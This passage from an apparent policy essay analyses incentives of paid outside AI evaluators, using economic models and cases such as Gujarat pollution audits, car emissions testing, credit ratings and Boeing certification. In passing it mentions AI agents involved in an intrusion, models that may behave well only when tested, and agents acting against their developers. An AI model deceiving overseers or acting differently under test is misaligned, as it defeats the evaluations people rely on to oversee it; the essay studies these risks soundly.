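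The same investigation also gives a partial answer to the objection, because outsiders with enough expertise to notice what is missing can ask for it. At first OpenAI gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers noted in their draft reports that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI eventually supplied 1,196 more or less overlapping transcripts that covered the vast majority of agents on the main board. Outside investigators still depend on a willing developer, and Wijk and colleagues admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some judgement calls in the editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

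Outsiders can find some gaps without the developer's help. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion in its own systems, and academic researchers can test any released model for bias. Neither route would have exposed the problem if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network.

More evaluators would not have fixed everything that went wrong. An outside team on site in late May might well have spotted the message board, as OpenAI's own staff did, and reported it to the same company. The tests would have stopped only if the report had reached someone who understood it and had the authority to stop them. An evaluator can supply missing expertise or attention, but the developer has to give someone the authority to stop tests, or a regulator has to require the developer to do so.

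## The principal-agent problem in hiring an outside evaluator

Anyone who sends an outside evaluator to assess a developer relies on someone with interests of their own. Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. In surgery, for example, the patient is the principal and the surgeon is the agent. The principal-agent problem is that the agent may not do what the principal wanted, because their interests differ and the principal cannot fully check the work.

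Part of the difficulty is hidden action, or choices the agent makes that the principal does not see, such as how hard to work. The auditor who tested hiring software in New York City on randomly generated scores still produced something that looked like an audit. The rest is hidden information, or relevant facts that only the agent knows. An evaluator under a nondisclosure agreement may have read logs that readers of its report will never see. A researcher at Redwood Research, who writes as Buck on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for publishing a conclusion that depends on facts left out of the report. He does not mean it as an insult, since the practice lets the public learn something from confidential material. But readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement as well as its honesty.

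When a law requires evaluation, the public delegates the task through a chain of parties. Under the FRONTIER Act, voters would rely on Congress, Congress on an Under Secretary of Commerce, and the Under Secretary on licensed verifiers. At each step, the party doing the work knows more about that work than the party that delegated it. For instance, the Under Secretary would see a verifier's report but would not know how many days the verifier had spent reading logs.

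### The developer as a second principal

In that chain the developer is only the subject of the test, but in practice it often acts as a second principal because it controls the evaluator's fee and access. Under the FRONTIER Act and similar state schemes, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The state schemes include California's SB 813, which failed this year, and a Connecticut pilot that allows the state to approve up to five independent verification organisations.

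The agency wants to know about every serious fault. The developer may want that too, since faults are cheaper to fix before customers find them, but the developer usually has reason to prefer a favourable published report. The strength of that preference depends partly on the law. SB 813 would have let developers who met a private body's standards earn a shield against lawsuits, and Connecticut's certification would help a company in court. Such benefits give developers more to gain from finding a verifier who will certify them.

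The developer also deals with the evaluator much more closely than the public does. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in the same report that companies can "almost dictate terms" to evaluators.

### When honesty pays

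Suppose an evaluator has found a serious fault and can either report it or give the model a false pass. Let *V* be the value of the next contract with the developer. The chance of being rehired is *a* after a pass and *b* after a fail. The chance that someone exposes a false pass is *q*, and the evaluator then loses *P* through lost work, fines or a damaged reputation.

An honest fail is then worth b × V to the evaluator, and a false pass is worth a × V − q × P. Honesty pays at least as well if b × V ≥ a × V − q × P, which rearranges to

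q × P ≥ (a − b) × V

The left side is the expected cost of exposure, and the right side is the evaluator's expected loss from annoying its client. Suppose the evaluator has a 90% chance of being rehired after a pass and a 50% chance after a fail, the next contract is worth $2 million, and exposure would cost $10 million. The right side is then (0.9 − 0.5) × $2 million = $800,000, so q, the probability of exposure, has to be at least 8%. The table changes one term at a time. The numbers are illustrative.

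| Change from the starting values | Chance of exposure needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| The next contract is worth $6 million, not $2 million | 24% |
| Exposure costs $2 million, not $10 million | 40% |
| The chance of being rehired after a fail is 10%, not 50% | 16% |
| The chance of being rehired after a pass is 60%, not 90% | 2% |
| The chance of being rehired is 90% after either result | 0% |

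A regulator has several ways to make honest reporting more profitable than a false pass, and some may be cheap. If it secretly re-tested one model in twelve and always caught a false pass, the chance of exposure, q, would be just over 8%. If its re-tests caught only half of the false passes, it would have to re-test about one model in six to reach the same q. A larger penalty also helps, but only up to the amount the evaluator has to lose. An evaluator with only $500,000 at stake would gain from a false pass even if exposure were certain.

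Exposure is least likely for the rarest disasters. Suppose a model has a fault that could contribute to a catastrophe, and there is a 1% chance that the catastrophe happens and investigators trace it to the evaluator. The loss from exposure, P, then has to be $80 million to deter the evaluator. A small nonprofit does not have that much to lose, so fear of being caught is a weak safeguard against the risks that American frontier-AI laws focus on.

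The condition assumes that the evaluator cares only about money and can give only two possible reports. Real evaluators can also soften a summary or put a finding in an appendix, which is harder to expose than a false pass.

Economists have studied a similar condition in credit ratings, where the company selling a bond pays an agency to rate the bond's risk of default. In the model in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), the agency gets a private signal of whether an investment is good or bad and proposes a rating, and the seller pays only if it wants the rating published. If the investment defaults and investors find that the agency had seen a bad signal, they ignore its ratings from then on. Bolton and colleagues prove that the agency tells the truth if its fee is smaller than the expected cost to its reputation, and otherwise rates everything as good. This corresponds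 to a = 1 and b = 0 in the inequality, with V as the fee.

### Shopping for a favourable result

A developer can get a misleading result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault, and each of three evaluators has an independent 20% chance of missing it. A developer that hires one of them has a 20% chance of a pass. If it hires all three and publishes only the best report, which economists call rating shopping, its chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

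Skreta and Veldkamp argue that shopping for a favorable rating becomes more rewarding when the thing being rated is more complex. If the true probability that a model is dangerous is 10%, three unbiased evaluators might estimate 9%, 10% and 11% for a simple property, and a developer gains little by choosing the lowest. For a complex property, they might estimate 2%, 10% and 18%. The average is the same, but the developer can publish 2%. Evaluations of the newest AI models are probably closer to the complex case, given that METR's estimates of one model's time horizon ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours.

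Letting developers choose their verifiers weakens a common argument for private verifiers, that competition will improve their standards. Competition helps if verifiers compete to find faults, but they may compete to please developers instead. In Bolton and colleagues' model, two rating agencies often serve investors worse than one. A second agency adds information, but it also gives the seller another chance at a good rating, and some investors take any published rating at face value. If no investors did, sellers would gain much less from shopping for ratings.

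Bolton and colleagues suggest having sellers pay before they see the rating, requiring publication of every rating, and overseeing the rating agencies' methods. Payment in advance removes the incentive to inflate ratings in their model, but it doesn't stop sellers from shopping for favorable ones, so publication has to be compulsory. It may also make agencies less careful, which is why their methods need oversight. An AI evaluator paid in advance would still have a reason to favor the developer if it hoped for another contract.

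Compulsory publication would not help if the developer refused to let anyone test. Buck describes the resulting dilemma for outsiders who rate developers. If they give secretive developers their best guess, those with something to hide gain by staying silent. If they assume the worst, a developer can say the raters have no idea what is going on. He recalls that the ratings project AI Lab Watch initially rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and that some Google DeepMind staff then found the project less credible. The dilemma may be less severe if developers with good results tend to disclose them, because silence is then evidence of a problem, and a well-calibrated guess should already account for it.

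### Why the choice of property matters

The choice of property affects how easily an evaluator can cut corners. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied agents with several tasks, some hard to measure. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover.

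A simplified version of their model explains why. An agent spends t₁ days on one task and t₂ on another. The principal pays a fixed amount β, plus α₁ for each day's worth of measured results on the first task and α₂ on the second. If the agent minds only the total number of days worked, then, leaving risk aside, it gets

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ + β − C(t₁ + t₂)

where C is the cost of the effort. Moving a day from one task to the other does not change C, so the agent moves every day it can to whichever task pays more. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and even a tiny reward for the first will draw all the effort away from the second. With a fixed fee, α₁ is also zero, and the agent loses nothing by dividing the days as the principal asked.

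If the second task can be measured only roughly, the principal could in theory still tie pay to performance on both tasks. But the agent's income would then depend partly on luck, and a cautious agent would want compensation for that risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore find that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for the others. This could explain why so many people earn a fixed wage even when part of their work is easy to measure.

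An evaluator with 20 days might plan to spend ten running a biology benchmark and ten searching for signs that the model deceives its overseers. Anyone can count the finished benchmark questions, but a search that finds nothing looks much the same whether the evaluator was thorough or careless. If the fee or the prospect of more work depends on visible output, the evaluator will spend less than ten days searching. A non-financial reward, such as a number that journalists can quote, may have the same effect.

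Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the principal should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A regulator could buy benchmark runs from one organisation at a price per test and pay another a fixed fee for open-ended investigation. Buck also doubts that the same organisation should both produce test results and judge a company's overall risk, though his reason is that the two tasks need different skills.

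Another of their results is that the harder an agent's main job is to measure, the more strictly the principal should limit the agent's other activities. This is relevant to the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators Anthropic agreed in September to embed. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. If Accenture's evaluators miss something subtle, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the evaluators were unlucky, careless or lenient toward a business partner.

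The chance of exposure also depends on the property being evaluated, because outsiders can repeat a benchmark on a released model but not a review of how an unreleased model behaved on the company's own servers.

An evaluator can also please a developer without reporting anything false, by agreeing to test only what the model is likely to pass. Then there is no false pass to expose, so q is zero and the penalty never applies, however large it is. Even strict rules on honest reporting cannot prevent this unless someone other than the developer helps choose the target property.

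### A simulated market for evaluations

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market to explore how the people who make, test, buy and regulate AI affect each other. Six developers compete for 51 groups of consumers over 40 monthly rounds. An evaluator publishes benchmark scores, and a regulator, a news outlet and four kinds of funder react to events. In some runs, language models make the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders, while in others fixed rules do. Developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work without knowing exactly which skills each benchmark rewards, though they can learn from their scores. The simulated participants can't see how well each product serves consumers, but the researchers can, and they compare this with the published scores.

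The researchers mainly tested whether keeping benchmark questions secret makes scores more trustworthy. In the runs with language models, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and consumers' satisfaction on ten of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on three. One of the three was a test of clinical reasoning, whose secret version gave less weight to knowledge and more to reasoning. Developers had already concentrated on reasoning because the other benchmarks rewarded it, so their clinical scores rose although their products served clinical users no better. When the researchers counted only the satisfaction of consumers with a strong need for safety, the effect of secrecy reversed on four of the 13 benchmarks.

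In a smaller experiment, closer to the principal-agent problem, the evaluator became a company that charged for each submission and gave paying customers early information about new benchmarks. Developers could submit several versions of a model and keep the best score. Repeated submissions have a real precedent. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models. If ten versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

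Dave and colleagues ran this experiment only twice with language models. The gap between scores and satisfaction widened slightly both times, by 0.011 and 0.008, on a scale where the developers' initial skills ranged from about 0.1 to 0.55. Market concentration fell in both runs, whereas it tended to rise in 30 runs with fixed rules. The simulated evaluator never misreports a score, so the experiment covers shopping and privileged access, not dishonesty. The researchers offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, which seems right because they chose what consumers need and which skills each benchmark rewards.

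### Are evaluators likely to be lenient?

The argument that they are goes roughly as follows:

1. An evaluator wants its next engagement, for the money or for the access.
2. The developer decides whether the evaluator gets it.
3. Developers are more likely to bring back evaluators whose reports they like.
4. Evaluation involves judgement, so an evaluator can make a report more favourable without inventing anything.
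5. Readers are unlikely to find out, or the evaluator would lose little if they did.
6. So evaluators will tend to be lenient.

The point about judgement is well supported, since METR had three defensible ways to score the same cheating. Developers also clearly control the next engagement for tests before release. That control doesn't extend to everyone. Buck says Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them.

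The premise about whom developers rehire is the least certain. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6 Astra after SecureBio had reported weak safeguards in the previous model. It also chose METR as an embedded assessor after METR's researchers had published an unflattering account of the Hugging Face breach. These cases suggest that b, the chance of being rehired after a bad report, can be high, at least when a company is under public scrutiny and would look worse for dropping its critics. But if an evaluator lost access after a harsh report, the public might never learn of it.

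CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. That fear would lower q whatever the reason for the firings, because staff are among the few people who could tell when an evaluator has missed or softened something.

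Defenders of the current evaluators can reply that evaluators depend on their reputation, which is a good reply where others can check the results. But Bolton and colleagues include reputation in their model and still find that rating agencies inflate ratings when exposure is unlikely enough or the fee is high enough. Evaluators also have a reputation among developers, who may remember which of them were easy to work with. Evidence on how inspectors behave in other industries bears on which reputation matters more.

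Most of the leading evaluators are nonprofits with a safety mission, which also affects their incentives. If an evaluator would hate to give a false pass, that aversion adds a cost, M, to the left side of the inequality, so honesty is the better choice when q × P + M ≥ (a − b) × V. With the starting numbers, an evaluator that minded a false pass as much as losing $800,000 would be honest even if exposure were impossible. Many people who chose this work probably mind giving a false pass more than that.

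A sense of mission can increase the right side as well. A nonprofit that believes its tests prevent disasters will highly value being able to test the next model, and it may fear that a laxer evaluator would take its place. Softening one paragraph now could seem a small concession for years of access. A reader who replied to Buck's notes compared the position to that of someone whose sibling confides in them and then does something seriously wrong. If they told their parents, the sibling would stop confiding in them, but keeping quiet would make them complicit.

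### Evaluators who take no fee

Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as in larger, well-established industries. METR takes no payment from AI companies. It relies on donations and declines any made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. If the fee is the only thing that tempts an evaluator to favor a developer, METR does not face that temptation.

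But access can create much of the same incentive as a fee. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and its free tokens give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Suppose free tokens and early access are worth $2 million a year to an evaluator, and a developer would be 40 percentage points less likely to offer them again after a bad report. The right side of the inequality is then $800,000, the same as with a paid contract.

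In some ways, controlling access gives a developer less influence over an evaluator than paying it a fee does. A donor-funded evaluator can still pay its staff after a developer denies it access, and it can test released models without permission, as METR did with DeepSeek-R1. But its donors also become principals, and donors who worry about AI may prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones. METR has many donors, which limits the influence of any one of them.

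An evaluator can also reduce the risk of being excluded over a harsh report by covering several developers at once. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk that AI agents used inside companies would act against their developers. Buck notes that METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) withholds some attribution and deliberately makes the companies hard to compare. A company is less likely to exclude an evaluator over a finding that readers can't attribute to it, but it also feels less pressure to fix the problem.

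METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers therefore know which redactions matter, though they still have to take METR's word for it.

Outside evaluators depend most on the developer for access when they assess properties they cannot study by themselves, such as how a model behaves during training or whether the developer's monitors catch misbehaviour. Changing who pays would not remove this dependence. Under a plan published by Tech Policy Press, a common fund would select and pay assessors, but the developer would still have to give them access.

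## What other industries show about paid inspectors

Factories, garages, websites, banks and aircraft makers have all paid for inspections of their own work, some for decades. In a few of these industries, researchers have compared the inspectors' reports with the truth, which is much harder to do for AI.

### A randomised experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row.

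Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator from 2009. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left a random half of the plants in the old system and changed four things for the others:

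- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

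Near the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. In the table, "just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the legal maximum, and "dust" means suspended particulate matter.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
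| Re-checkers' dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, while re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The invented readings clustered just below the limit, where they attracted little attention. The new system removed about 80% of the false reports.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. Gujarat's auditors had no safety mission like METR's, and evaluators who care about the outcome might behave differently. But the result suggests that a firm's reputation is weak evidence about its next report if the terms of the work change.

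Plants polluted less once the reports became more accurate. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The estimated fall shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings, though they believe those readings are genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The way the regulator penalized plants probably explains this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report would expose them to penalties, a pressure largely missing from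 New York City's Local Law 144.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show whether it matters more who pays, who chooses or who re-checks. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise their timing. They also argue that each part needs the others. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. The experiment lasted only two years, so it could not show whether plants would eventually learn to bribe the re-checkers. About a fifth of plants in each group filed no audit in either year, so the reform did nothing about plants that avoided inspection altogether.

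Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could influence who audited which plant. Plants still pay for their audits, at a fixed price, but no longer choose their auditors. India's national rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

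### Re-checking an AI evaluation

The re-checks worked because everyone agreed on how to measure dust from a chimney. Some AI tests could be re-checked in a similar way. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts. A second evaluator could run the same prompts and compare the figures, as long as OpenAI kept that version of the model and its safeguards available.

Evaluators who search for signs that a model deceives its overseers have no agreed result to check their findings against. If two honest evaluators often reach estimates that differ by a factor of two, a re-check will not expose one who understates a worrying figure by 20%. A bonus for agreement could do harm, because evaluators could earn it most safely by running the tests the re-checker is likely to run, and one who found something nobody else had looked for would lose the bonus.

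A regulator could still check an evaluator's work, even if it can't check the conclusion. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have skipped measurements, and logs and transcripts would show whether an AI evaluator had done the same. Rahman (2012), a theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues cite, offers another option, in which the principal secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a regulator could have a developer train a hidden fault into some copies of a model and count how many evaluators find it. The regulator would then know the right answer for the planted faults, even for a property without an agreed measure, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

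An agreed measure can still fail if the thing being measured behaves differently when tested. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* explains that Volkswagen installed devices that detected when a car was in a laboratory and changed how it ran there. A second laboratory using the same procedure would have got the same wrong result. METR worries that AI models may likewise behave well only under test, and independent re-checkers would not solve that problem unless they tested differently.

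### Drivers who choose their garage

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers a period when the state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage could not charge more for a pass, but it could still gain from passing a car because drivers also bring their cars in for repairs. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

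Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more rival meant that roughly one in 100 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

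Busy areas might have higher pass rates for reasons other than cheating, so the researchers made two further comparisons. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's police cars, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. The second comparison used a rule change that made cheating harder on cars built after 2000. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this resets several indicators that show whether the car has since been driven far enough for its computer to detect faults. Cars built from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unset, and later cars with only one. Each rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

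This is good evidence that clients' freedom to choose their inspector can lead to leniency, even when the fee is the same for every result. It also shows that income from outside the test can matter more than the fee. Tech Policy Press recounts that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from consulting for the company. Accenture's separate business with Anthropic deserves attention for the same reason.

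The researchers inferred leniency from pass rates, so they did not measure total cheating. They cite studies from California, Mexico and New York which estimate that testers fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. In 2010, state inspectors carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, at least one per station, and revoked or suspended 175 licences. These checks raised the chance of exposure, but apparently not enough to meet the honesty condition.

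Few of the testers seem to have been personally corrupt. They earned hourly wages, undercover operations found few bribes, and testers who changed jobs adopted their new employer's pass rates. An AI evaluator that hires principled staff may therefore still become lenient if it depends on its clients.

Two other studies suggest that New York is not unusual. *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) analysed 22.5 million roadworthiness tests from Sweden and found more leniency where there was more competition, even though the state had designed the market to discourage leniency. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder) found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. A stricter limit does less than it appears to if testers have room to manipulate results to fall below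 it.

AI developers cannot switch evaluators as easily as drivers switch garages, since a new evaluator needs time to learn their systems. But losing a client hurts an evaluator with four or five possible clients far more than it hurts a garage. The finding for newer cars, that competition had less effect when testers had less discretion, probably transfers best. A regulator could apply this to AI by fixing the questions, the model version and the scoring in advance. That would suit a benchmark much better than an open-ended investigation, so evaluators could end up most trustworthy on the properties that are easiest to standardise.

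### Seals that attract the wrong applicants

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million popular ones, using data from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to sites with disposable email addresses to count the junk mail, and installed the sites' programs to look for spyware. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the 924 TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

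Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, which occurs when an offer attracts the people or firms that the party making it least wants. Dubious sites had the most to gain from looking safe, and TRUSTe rarely turned them away because it relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 had a bad rating, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006, though Edelman had to assume that sites had not changed their behaviour since.

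TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful one had to change something first. It also said its standards covered consumer privacy, which SiteAdvisor was not measuring. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. So part of the gap arose because the seal covered privacy while many users thought it covered something else. An AI company certified for its handling of catastrophic risk could benefit from the same confusion.

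The rest of TRUSTe's defence looks weaker in light of a later FTC case. The FTC approved a final order against TRUSTe over a complaint that, between 2006 and 2013, it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it promised (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe's chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had done the reviews in most cases (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014).

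Sites also paid a rival, BBBOnLine, up to $7,000 a year for its privacy seal, but it examined applicants in more detail. SiteAdvisor rated only three of BBBOnLine's 287 certified sites untrustworthy, about 1%. With numbers this small, the advantage could be chance, but it suggests that a certifier's checks matter as well as who pays for them. The stricter checks did not make the seal popular, however, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals when it closed the programme to new applicants.

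Edelman's data mainly show who applies when certification is voluntary and lightly checked, not whether getting a seal changed how any site behaved. Connecticut's AI pilot has some of the same features. Certification there would help a company in court, so developers expecting lawsuits have the most to gain from applying. Illinois's audits avoid this problem because they are compulsory for large developers.

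### Credit ratings before 2008

The US commission that investigated the financial crisis reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that the rating agency Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

That failure does not by itself show that the fees bond sellers pay for their ratings were to blame. The agencies' models greatly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams that assessed complex bundles of debt at the same agency. The team that monitored ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and the difference between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies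 by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which faulty models alone would not explain.

Competition did not help here either. Becker and Milbourn, cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market, much as Bolton and colleagues' theory predicts.

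These studies were not randomised, so they cannot rule out every other difference between the agencies or teams as an explanation for their results. But the crisis is a warning that AI evaluators may favour their clients, and that honest evaluators who share the same methods may all make the same mistakes. Changing who pays evaluators would help only with the first problem.

### The PIP breast implants

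For years the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. In the EU, a medical device manufacturer chooses and pays a private organisation, called a notified body, to check its devices before sale. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company.

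TÜV Rheinland visited the French breast implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Its job was to check PIP's quality system, and it neither tested the implants nor examined the business records, which could have revealed purchases of the wrong silicone. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sent PIP's founder to prison for it. Because PIP had gone bankrupt, many women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

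The litigation concerned what an inspector owes to people who never hired it. In a case brought by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, the EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left liability to national law, and Germany's highest civil court then dismissed Schmitt's claim. But in 2021 an appeal court in Paris held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

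PIP's staff hid the evidence before visits, and a government inspector who announced visits and looked only at the quality system might have missed it too. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether the fee made TÜV Rheinland less curious. It does show that a narrow task can protect an inspector legally while leaving patients exposed, and that liability works slowly as a deterrent, since the Paris ruling came more than ten years after the fraud ended. The EU has since required surprise audits of device makers. AI evaluators who arrive on agreed dates to answer agreed questions, as the investigators of the Hugging Face breach did, are in a similar position to TÜV Rheinland, although those investigators at least noticed that their transcripts were incomplete.

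### Boeing's own staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its aircraft certification work. They answer to the FAA for their findings, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

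Congressional investigators later published a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing had extended the software to low-speed flight late in development, and it admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the change.

The crashes don't show that delegation is generally worse than government inspection. The FAA relied on delegation for decades while flying became much safer, and government inspectors lacking the same information might also have approved the aircraft. In 2020, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve each company employee who does this work and banned companies from interfering with them.

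Boeing's certification staff had the deep access that AI evaluators want, but they still faced pressure. Embedded evaluators at AI companies are better placed in one respect, because another organisation employs them. But they still rely on the company's staff for facts, and Mikita Balesni's account of frightened colleagues at OpenAI suggests how fear can stop staff from sharing them.

### Where paid inspection has worked

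Some clients will pay for accurate audits. In a separate study of Gujarat's old audit market, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even though most of the market sold readings that suited the client. A plant might want an accurate audit if its customers care about pollution or if it needs to know how much it emits. An AI developer worried about the risks of its own model has a similar reason to hire a tough evaluator.

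The best example is boiler inspection, the trade TÜV Rheinland grew out of. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV. The owners paid for their own inspections, but they had good reason to want strict ones, because a faulty boiler could destroy their own factory and the association would share the cost. PIP's implants, by contrast, harmed people outside the company, and nobody knew whether the inspector would have to pay.

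Some AI risks resemble boiler explosions. A company whose agents might wreck its own servers wants to know about the danger, and an insurer that had to pay for the damage would want a strict inspector. But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which faults were dangerous, and each explosion was small enough for them to cover. Neither is true of an AI-assisted epidemic. Most of the victims would be strangers to the developer, and the damage could bankrupt any insurer.

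## What makes an evaluator independent

An inspector can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. Boeing's certification staff had deep access to the aircraft they checked, but Boeing paid their salaries. TÜV Rheinland was a separate company, but it visited PIP on dates that PIP knew in advance and looked only at the quality system.

An AI evaluator's independence depends most on six things: where its money comes from, who chooses its questions, what it can see, who picks its staff, who controls what it publishes, and how close its people are, socially and in outlook, to the people they assess. Access matters because an evaluator that sees only what the developer selects depends on the developer for its conclusions, even if it takes no money from it. METR needed nobody's permission to test DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 or to publish the results, but it could not see the company's internal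 records. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their companies, on terms that strengthen some of these aspects of independence and weaken others.

### Promises and demands in September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, with embedded evaluators as the first step. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" at OpenAI to the same day. The pledge was a large change for OpenAI, which since GPT-4 had mostly given outside teams early versions of a model to test before release.

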